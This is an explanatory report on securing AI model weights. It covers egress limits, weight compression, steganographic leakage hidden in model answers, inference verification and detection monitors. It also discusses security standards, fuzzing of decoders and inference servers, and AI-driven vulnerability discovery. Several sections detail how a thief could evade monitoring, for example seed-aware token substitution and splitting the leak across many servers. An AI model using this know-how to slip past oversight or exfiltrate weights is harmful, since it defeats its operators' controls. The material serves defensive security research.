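An attacker who can read the weights still has to get them out of the operator's network, a step known as exfiltration. This is harder than stealing most secrets because the weights are so large. The time it takes is

time = size ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them, and the permitted rate is how much data can leave in a given time. An operator can lower that rate with an egress limit, a cap on outbound traffic. For weights of 1,000 GB, the formula gives:

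| Outbound connection | Compression | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | None | About 13 minutes |
| 50 GB a day | None | 20 days |
| 50 GB a day | Fourfold | 5 days |

At 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) a second, an intruder could copy out the whole model before anyone had looked into the first alert. If a limit on outbound traffic stretched the copying to twenty days, the security team would have a reasonable chance of finding the intruder.

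An egress limit does little to protect small amounts of data. Under a limit of 50 GB a day, an attacker could send out a stolen storage key immediately, and the 10.8 MB of leftover prompts that researchers recovered from llama.cpp in about 19 seconds.

### One limit for all the servers

Limiting each server's outbound traffic separately can be almost useless against an attacker who controls many servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1,000 GB model, each server sends only 100 MB, so with a limit of 50 GB a day per server, the theft takes about three minutes.

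An attacker may be able to control that many machines, because a company's inference servers usually run the same software, and a malicious image that works on one will often work on the others. The cap therefore has to apply to the servers' combined traffic, at a point that all of it passes through.

The limit on outbound traffic also has to cover every route a thief could use. If a company serves its model from 20 data centres and limits each one to 50 GB a day, a total of 1,000 GB can still leave each day. Downloads from cloud storage need a cap too, in case the thief has a stolen storage key.

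### How low the limit can go

The operator can't set the limit below what customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce that amount. It starts from rough estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If so, under a limit that only just accommodates normal traffic, copying the weights out would take about one day. A reader commenting on the paper estimates 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. With those ranges, it could take anywhere from about two hours to ten days.

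These times apply if the thief uses the entire connection. That would leave customers without answers, and someone would quickly notice. A thief who used a tenth of the connection would need ten times as long.

The idea of relying on upload limits is usually credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024. He argued that a developer's best model might never send out much more data than its weights contain. If a model generates vastly more text than it saw in training, its developer would probably do better to spend some of the money spent running it on training a better model. The amount of output therefore tends not to far exceed the amount of training data, which grows with the size of the model. The total excludes prompts, which travel inwards, and any reasoning hidden from users.

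If the total really is that small, a cap could make copying the weights out take longer than they would stay worth stealing. Counting bytes is simple, so a small separate device can enforce the cap even if an attacker controls every inference server behind it.

Greenblatt illustrated this with a future model of 100,000 GB that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of 8 billion people:

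- 8 billion × 100,000 = 800 trillion tokens
- at 0.1 bits per token: 10,000 GB, a tenth of the weights
- at 1 bit per token: 100,000 GB, as much as the weights

Ordinary text takes up roughly 30 bits per token, so limiting outbound traffic depends on compressing the model's answers. One way is to place a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the protected network. The data centre and the receiver both use it to predict the next token, and the data centre sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. Early experiments with small open models compressed text to slightly below 1 bit per token, but not close to 0.1.

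The example also assumes weights at least ten times larger than the estimates for current models. Greenblatt later became less optimistic because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models. It isn't clear that this trend has continued among the largest models. The same reader cites Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 will have 6 trillion.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

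Developers already quantise models to run them more cheaply, for instance from 16 bits per number to 4. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to run fast and still give good answers. A thief can compress the weights further if they are willing to repair the model before using it.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a shared list. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. Finally, they rebuilt the full set of weights and trained the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

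Two versions of Qwen2, an open model, were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The original weights use 16 bits each.

| Model and original score | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 56.5 | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, 70.5 | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
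| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The small model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, while a leading conventional method reduced it to chance performance. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The repair took a billion tokens of training, around 0.01% of the original amount. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that performed at chance, so the knowledge came from the compressed file.

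The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, so this result doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the new method and the conventional one scored about the same.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They did not repair this model or test it on any task, so the evidence is only weak. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to harder skills, such as long programming tasks.

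Still, 14-fold compression would shrink 1,000 GB of 16-bit weights to about 72 GB, which would take less than a day and a half to send at 50 GB a day. If the server already stores each weight in 4 bits, compressing to 1.15 bits makes the weights only 3.5 times smaller. Compression also takes computing work on the victim's machines, which the operator might notice, although the thief could compress the weights a piece at a time.

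Brown and colleagues tried three defences. One was to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10%.

Another defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could largely undo this for a single layer with a standard matrix calculation and a little training. Recovering an entire model this way looked much harder.

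The researchers were most positive about a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full record survived further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Heavy compression changes the weights far more than light training does, so it could damage the watermark. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it can help the owner prove that a model is stolen and work out which data centre it came from.

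### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A careful operator may inspect outgoing traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer to a user. Brown and colleagues assume that the operator does this, and that the thief has already taken over the server but can't enter the building. The thief opens many accounts and uses steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking content, to put pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive.

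For their estimate, they take a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3,600 GB at 16 bits each, and a thief with 200,000 accounts. They assume that a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. Their inputs give these times:

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
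| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters as much as the compression, so a company could generate images and speech on separate machines and let the servers that hold the language model's weights send out only text.

Brown and colleagues also calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. If p is 0.1%, compression raises the chance of success for text from 0.2% to 83%. But that value of p is a guess, and the calculation assumes p stays the same however much data the thief sends. If p were 10%, the thief with text and images would succeed 68% of the time with compression and about four times in a million without it. The assumption of 32-fold compression is also optimistic, since the small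 Qwen2 model had already lost eight points at 28-fold.

### Checking answers by running the model again

If "big" and "large" would both fit in a sentence, a hijacked server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The sentence reads normally either way, so a filter that looks for strange text may miss the hidden bit.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by repeating the calculation. A language model scores every possible next token, and in vLLM the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, input and seed should get the same token. If the repeated calculation gives "big" but the server wrote "large", something is wrong.

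In this design, a server at the edge of the network logs each input, output and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the log and runs the same model on it. This takes less computing time than producing the answers did, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

The sample can be small. At 1 TB of text a day and 2 KB per message, the company sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry hidden data, checking 0.02% of all messages should find about a thousand of them.

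An honest server can give different outputs for the same input. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the number of users. When two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one is picked. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were this close. The verifier has to tolerate these mismatches, so a thief can hide data among them.

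The number of tokens the verifier would accept at each position limits how much data a thief can hide in an answer. A position with n acceptable tokens can carry up to log₂(n) bits, so it can carry no hidden data if only one token is acceptable and one bit if two are. Adding this up over the whole answer gives the most a thief could send without being flagged, even with a hiding method nobody has thought of yet.

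For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, a thief who could have copied 1,000 GB in one day would need more than 200 days, and the company may have released a better model by then.

The false-alarm rate behind this result is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another. Among a million honest tokens, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100.

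The scheme also requires that the attacker not control the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues tested it with text. If users can send images and the verifier decodes them with the same faulty library, an image that compromises the first server could also compromise the verifier. An operator would need to use a different decoder on the verifier or run the decoder in a strong sandbox.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

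A security team can't investigate every odd token, so it needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left that rule to the operator. The choice is hard because even a very reliable test will eventually give a false alarm if a company runs it millions of times.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a detection rule with a guarantee. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch, and by a number of at most 1 otherwise. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200.

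Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply by 5.5 when it sees one and by 0.5 when it doesn't. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If a thief's hidden data raises the share of suspicious answers to 50%, the average becomes 3, and the score soon climbs.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a score of this kind will ever reach 200 on honest traffic to 1 in 200, no matter how long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they measured the honest rate wrongly, so the total chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

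The real monitor combines seven such scores. Each ignores mismatches where the gap between the two leading tokens is below a certain threshold, because rounding is less likely to cause a mismatch when the gap is wide.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models against two kinds of attacker. The first attacker could not see the seed, so it didn't know which token the verifier would expect. The monitor caught it in all 1,000 simulated runs on every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. The second attacker knew the seed and changed tokens only where a mismatch would look innocent. The monitor caught between all and none of this attacker's runs, depending on the model and on how fast the data leaked.

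An attacker with full control of the server may well know the seed, so the second result is more relevant. The monitor can miss very slow leakage. This may not matter much for a terabyte of weights, because the theft could take too long to be worthwhile, but the monitor does not protect small secrets such as passwords.

The team also tried the older token-by-token test with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the test's most serious category. Used this way, the test missed every attacker who couldn't see the seed and gave false alarms in nearly all the honest runs. These results count against using the test with that rule, but they don't affect the upper limit on leakage that Rinberg and colleagues calculated.

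The 1% guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor. A new model, different hardware, an update to the serving software or a shift in what users ask may require setting it up again. The simulated runs also reuse just 250 answers per model, so detection rates on a large commercial service may differ.

### Anthropic's limits and RAND's security levels

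At least one developer, Anthropic, limits outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4 as part of a security standard called ASL-3.

Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught. It said that its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, and that setting limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. It suggested that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

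Some of Anthropic's other measures would help less against an attack through an image decoder. For example, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. But an inference server has to load the weights to run the model, so an attacker who hijacks it could get them without going through those steps.

Anthropic rewrote the policy behind ASL-3 in February 2026, so the 2025 description may not match the current controls. Securing large weights evidently remained a concern, since a risk report Anthropic published that month discussed "multi-terabyte model weights", according to the reader's comment on text compression.

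How strict a limit needs to be depends on who is trying to get past it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise:

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
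| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

Later work has used these levels as targets. For example, Rinberg and colleagues present inference verification as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is roughly comparable to SL3, though weaker against insiders. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown vulnerabilities.

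The standard would cover a criminal who used the published vLLM vulnerability, but it might well not cover a group that secretly found its own flaw in an image-decoding library, as the attackers who exploited the libwebp bug did in 2023.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models from their data centres, so the weights are only as safe as the least secure site that holds them.

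In late 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own standard, which requires strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The three cloud companies compete with Anthropic in AI, and their executives could in principle order staff to open the machines and extract the weights. An egress limit would not prevent this, because someone with access to the building can carry out a disk. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, but pointed out that the standard made no exception for unlikely attackers.

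Anthropic's staff gave two main answers. One security executive replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including partners' clouds. Another senior employee said the standard excludes this threat because a May 2025 policy update had removed "sophisticated insiders" from its scope.

The disagreement then shifted to who counts as an insider. The standard uses the word while discussing "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean people who work for Anthropic. The critic seems right about this. The senior employee later said that the standard did, after all, cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and believed that Anthropic was well protected against them.

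One participant in the discussion defended Amazon's cloud, whose hardware is designed so that even Amazon's staff cannot get into customers' machines. An outside security company had reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims about it. The critic answered that a skilled team with unlimited time alone with the hardware could probably still get in, and cited a paper from Anthropic on the extra protections that data centres would need.

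Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including access approvals, audit logs and tests by outside experts. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these would stop a determined cloud company, because the contracts and detailed test results are private. The critic made a good case that the wording was misleading, but a weaker case that the protection was inadequate.

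### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a developer's weights through a bug in its serving software. The studies of compression and inference verification don't provide one, because they assume the attacker already controls the server.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who wants to use a stolen model in private has good reason to stay quiet. A company without good records of its outbound traffic might never find out, since a compressed copy of a large model could be smaller than an ordinary nightly backup.

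## How the bugs are found and whether attackers use them

The usual way to find memory bugs in a decoder is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. Decoders suit this method because each takes a single file and can process a small one in a fraction of a second. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the code each file reaches:

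1. The fuzzer starts with a collection of small valid files, called seeds.
2. It changes a copy of one, for example by flipping a few bits or joining it to part of another file.
3. It runs the decoder on the changed file and records which branches of the code ran.
4. If the file reached a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. If the decoder crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for a programmer to examine.

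Programmers usually combine this with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program's memory accesses and stops the program when an access falls outside a buffer. Without it, an overflow that damaged nothing important could go unnoticed.

Fuzzers get through a decoder's checks much faster when they keep the files that reach new code. For example, a decoder might continue only if a file contains a particular four-byte label. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. But if the decoder checks one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer can keep that file and move on to the next byte. It then needs roughly 256 guesses for each byte, or about 1,000 in all.

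Google (2014) described a fuzzing campaign against FFmpeg that began with simple changes to sample files on about 500 processor cores and grew to 2,000 cores with better methods. After more than two years, FFmpeg's developers had made 1,120 fixes for the bugs it found, only some of which were security problems. Google's OSS-Fuzz service now fuzzes FFmpeg and many other open-source projects continuously.

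### A bug that survived 16 years of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video codecs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the bug to a 2003 design choice that became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

H.264 divides a frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups these into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring one, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame.

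Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so the largest possible value is 65,535. FFmpeg uses that value to mark positions that no slice covers. But the slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last slice in a frame with 65,536 slices gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg can then mistake padding for a neighbour of a macroblock in that slice and write a few bytes outside its buffer.

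Ordinary video uses a few slices per frame. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,160 macroblocks, so even one slice per macroblock would be far below the limit. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), which cites Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug.

Coverage guidance probably didn't help because slice 40,000 runs the same code as slice 4. A file with more slices reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer would not keep it. The libwebp overflow was also hard to reach by chance because it required a rare combination of lookup tables. A fuzzer designed for one format can target such combinations, but only if a programmer has thought of them.

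The H.264 bug is probably not very useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### Fuzzing a whole inference server

Some bugs in inference servers appear only when several requests run at the same time, so a fuzzer that tests one file after another will miss them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built for this problem. Its input is a timed list of valid requests that specifies when each client sends a request, cancels it or disconnects. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different lists, while monitoring response times, errors and the KV cache.

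Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes because a model can legitimately respond to the same prompt in different ways. GRIEF repeats a suspicious run with the randomness turned off and finds the first token that differs. If the original token was almost as likely as the new one, GRIEF attributes the difference to rounding and discards the case. It treats a large gap in likelihood as evidence of a bug.

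The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference server. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed ten. Two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown adds up to only 13:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or poor isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| One user's requests slowing down other users' | 4 | 2 |
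| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

One of the isolation bugs lets one user's request corrupt the answer to another's. In a test, Qwen3-8B, an open model, was given an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. It answered 87 in all ten trials when the request ran alone. When a specially timed second request ran at the same time, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The server reported no error.

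The paper's experiments only weakly support its description of one kind of wrong answer as a value copied from another request. When the researchers replaced the attacker's prompt with unrelated text or a long series of digits, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. The attacker could therefore disturb an answer but not control what it became. The paper also gives no evidence that the attacker could read the other user's prompt, so this attack is quite different from the memory leak in Ollama.

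In another test, a single client slowed a vLLM server almost to a standstill by sending valid requests one at a time. Before the attack, eight other clients had completed 3,618 requests, typically receiving the first token after 12 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, typically after 19 seconds. Performance recovered when the attack stopped.

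GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model for a particular use. When requests for several adapters arrived close together while the KV cache was nearly full, the server's list of active adapters stopped matching the ones it had loaded, and the server shut down.

None of these three examples is a heap overflow, and stricter checks on individual requests would not have caught them. GRIEF uses synthetic text prompts, so its results provide little evidence about image decoders.

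Liu and colleagues' study of 929 bugs in five inference engines offers a rough comparison for images. Nine bugs came from poor support for images and other media, and ten from faulty request parsing, or about 1% each. The media bugs include ordinary mistakes, such as vLLM failing to merge the embeddings of an image and a text correctly.

That 1% probably understates the security risk. The bugs come from the engines' own issue trackers up to December 2024, but people normally report an overflow in FFmpeg or libwebp to those projects rather than to the engines. The sample also covers bugs of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with attackers. Over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss many of them.

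### AI systems that search for bugs

Since late 2024, AI systems have also found real vulnerabilities by reading source code and testing their guesses. One of these systems, Big Sleep, is an agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities Big Sleep had reported. Dataconomy (2025) names FFmpeg and the image-editing suite ImageMagick as the main programs affected.

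Big Sleep's report of one bug led to a public argument. The bug was in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a LucasArts video format, and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop". According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, they asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search volunteers' "hobby code" with AI and then expect the volunteers to fix the bugs.

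They also had a deadline under a policy that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero and Big Sleep. Google publicly names the affected product within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. The developers have 90 days to fix the bug before Google publishes the details. If they do, Google normally waits another 30 days so that users can update.

Willis defends the early notice as a way to shorten the "upstream patch gap", his term for the time between a fix in a library and its arrival in the products that use it. The notice lists the product and the dates but no technical details, and he calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google published this reasoning before the Smush dispute, so it isn't a reply to FFmpeg's developers, and it doesn't address their main complaint, which was about who does the work.

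vLLM's developers disclosed their video vulnerability almost five months after the FFmpeg bug that caused it was publicly recorded. That delay is a problem, but they could not have learned what to change from a notice that FFmpeg had an unspecified bug, and they would still have had to wait for OpenCV's developers to update their copy of FFmpeg.

The format's age is a weak reason to dismiss the report, because an attacker chooses the file type. JFrog, a software security company, makes this point about CVE-2026-8461, an overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a little-known video-editing codec. Every default build of FFmpeg includes that decoder. The FFmpeg developers' complaint about unpaid work is a much stronger objection.

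Anthropic got a friendlier response in April 2026, when FFmpeg publicly thanked it for sending working patches for the bugs its Claude Mythos Preview model had found.

Carlini and colleagues describe a fairly simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first rates each file by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and separate copies of the model then examine the most promising files, so that the researchers don't get the same bug hundreds of times. The model can run the program to test its ideas. Finally, another copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

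Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found bugs in the decoders for H.264, H.265, AV1 and other codecs. The researchers had seen no false reports among these bugs, because AddressSanitizer could confirm whether each one accessed memory outside a buffer. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of them, and many others were still in private disclosure.

The cost of finding bugs has probably fallen since. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* (Lin, 2026) claims that an agent from the security company depthfirst found 21 more vulnerabilities for about $1,000, or less than $50 each. Some had been in the code for 15 to 20 years. The company sells this agent, so it has an interest in the comparison, though it says it has a file that reproduces each bug. If the claim is right, the earlier searches by Google and Anthropic missed many bugs.

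### False reports and slow repairs

Bugs that don't reliably crash a program are harder to confirm than those in FFmpeg. Across all the open-source software Anthropic's models have searched, outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid and the rest false (Anthropic, 2026).

That rate may be too optimistic for maintainers, the people who look after these projects. "Valid" includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. It acknowledges that these may contain more mistakes.

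Some reports were also duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total fell between October and November because many of the reported findings repeated Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates describe real bugs, so they barely affect the 94.2%, but a volunteer still has to read each one and work out that it describes the same problem as another report.

Repairs are much slower than discovery. The earlier figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list:

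| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities that were patched doubled, but the number still awaiting a patch tripled. The final share should be higher, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix. A post on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

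The published part of Anthropic's list includes overflows in two image-processing libraries, ImageMagick and libvips. It also includes out-of-bounds reads in OpenEXR, a library for a film-industry image format, and in libass, which draws subtitles. The default vLLM image path runs through Pillow and uses none of these libraries, but a company that builds its own preprocessing could easily use one of them.

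### Who gains when patches arrive late

Making bugs easier to find can help defenders even when an attacker already knows about a bug. Google's *A summer of security* gives an example from SQLite, a widely used database library. Google's threat intelligence team had signs that attackers knew of a critical flaw in SQLite, and Big Sleep used this information to find the flaw. Once a fix is available, attackers can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs it.

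There is also some evidence that different people find the same bugs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 bugs on Anthropic's list that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If defenders often find the bugs that attackers have, fixing them is worthwhile. But attackers can also find the 4,458 bugs that haven't been fixed yet.

The blogger tosanjay writes that several other teams later found the 16-year-old H.264 bug with their own AI tools rather than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already published a description of the bug, and a bug is easier to find when you know roughly what to look for, so this is weak evidence that those teams could have found it first. Still, Lin's 21 bugs suggest that less famous tools can find new ones too.

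An attacker doesn't have to discover anything if the fix is public and the server is out of date. They can compare the old code with the new, see what changed, and build an exploit. The time available to use it is roughly

time available = delay in patching − time to build the exploit

For the FFmpeg overflow, 146 days passed between the public record and vLLM's disclosure. An attacker who needed 60 days to build an exploit would have had 86 days to use it, while one who needed five days would have had 141. By shortening exploit development, AI assistance makes a slow supply chain more dangerous even if it finds no new bugs.

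Anthropic's tests suggest that building exploits is getting much easier. The company gave its models vulnerabilities from Firefox's JavaScript engine that had already been fixed in a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Image decoders may be harder targets, because a picture usually gives an attacker fewer chances to inspect and rearrange memory than a JavaScript program does.

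Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run, once developers use these models to check code before releasing it. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, which could last quite a while for inference servers. Operators who rebuild their servers' containers within days of each fix should benefit as bugs become easier to find, but those who wait for FFmpeg, OpenCV and vLLM to update one after another are probably worse off.

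### Proofs of concept, scans and intrusions

Reports that attackers are "targeting" AI servers can refer to a proof of concept, a scan or an intrusion. A proof of concept shows that a bug can be triggered, usually on the researcher's own machine, and may only crash a program. A scan is a search for servers that run a certain program or version. An intrusion means that someone has broken into someone else's system.

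The technical evidence for the bugs in vLLM, Triton, Ollama and llama.cpp comes from researchers' proofs of concept. These show, to varying degrees, that an attack is possible, but not that criminals have used one. Attackers did use the libwebp bug, but the one likely victim that Citizen Lab identified was an iPhone user, not the operator of a model server.

The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and it adds a bug only when it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it. The libwebp bug has been in the catalogue since September 2023. CISA has noted a proof of concept for FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 overflow, but that is not reliable evidence that attackers have used the bug.

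A bug can be missing from the catalogue because nobody has noticed the attacks. The operator of a model server may see only a crash and a restart when a decoder exploit fails, and a successful exploit may not even cause a crash. Few operators keep the uploaded file that would explain what happened.

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were on the public internet, where an attacker might reach them. Such counts don't measure how many servers ran a vulnerable version or had been attacked.

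A honeypot, a decoy server that records what strangers do to it, gives better evidence of attackers' behaviour. However, many honeypots only imitate a program's web interface. One of these could record a request with a link to a malicious video, but it would not run FFmpeg on the video, so it could not show whether the exploit worked. Honeypots are better at recording simpler abuse, such as strangers sending prompts or trying stolen passwords.

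The attackers recorded on exposed AI servers have mostly wanted computing time and credentials, and they rarely need a memory bug to get either. A server without a login will run a stranger's prompts for free, and a badly configured one may expose its access keys. These attackers have little reason to spend weeks adapting a heap overflow to one version of vLLM. A group that wants the weights of a leading model has much more reason to do so, and would probably avoid trying the exploit on random servers, where a honeypot could record it.

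## Rewriting decoders in memory-safe languages

Unlike fixing bugs one at a time, rewriting a decoder in a memory-safe language can protect against bugs that nobody has found yet, because the language's rules and run-time checks apply to every ordinary access to memory. Rust is the usual choice for decoders, since it runs about as fast as C. Google has also designed a smaller language, Wuffs, for this kind of work. Programmers have rewritten decoders for several image formats, but few for video.

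### How Rust stops an overflow

Rust defends against heap overflows with bounds checks. As Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi explain in *Cross-Language Attacks*, a 2022 paper for the NDSS security conference, the compiler checks an array access in advance if the array's size and the index are both known. Otherwise it adds instructions that compare the two while the program runs.

In the attack on vLLM, FFmpeg wrote 9,600 bytes of brightness data into a colour buffer with room for 2,400. Like Go, Rust keeps track of a buffer's length and checks writes against it. A Rust decoder with the same mistake could fill positions 0 to 2,399, but the check would fail at position 2,400 and the program would stop with a panic before overwriting the function pointer further along. An attacker could still trigger the panic with a malformed video, but couldn't use it to take over the server.

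Depending on how the programmer has connected the decoder to Python, a panic may become an ordinary Python error that fails one request, or it may end the whole API server process. A well-written decoder would compare the sizes first and reject the file.

The same check limits the harm from integer overflows. In Rust's optimised builds, an integer that overflows wraps round without warning by default. A decoder that calculated 25 MB for a 4.3 GB picture would still request too small a buffer, but the check would stop it writing past the end.

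Rust prevents use-after-free bugs, which bounds checks don't catch, through ownership. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment there can be either one reference that can change the value or any number that can only read it. The compiler rejects a program if a reference could outlast the value it refers to.

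The video decoder that kept a pointer to the previous frame after releasing its buffer would therefore not compile in Rust. The use-after-free bug in llama-server would also be hard to write, because the worker would have to give up its reference to the vocabulary when it released the lock.

These rules also exclude some legitimate designs, such as a doubly linked list, where both neighbours of an item need to be able to change it. Go has no such restriction because it uses a garbage collector, which keeps memory allocated while any pointer to it remains. According to Mergendahl and colleagues, garbage collection can take about 25% of processor time in some programs.

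### The same bug in C and Go

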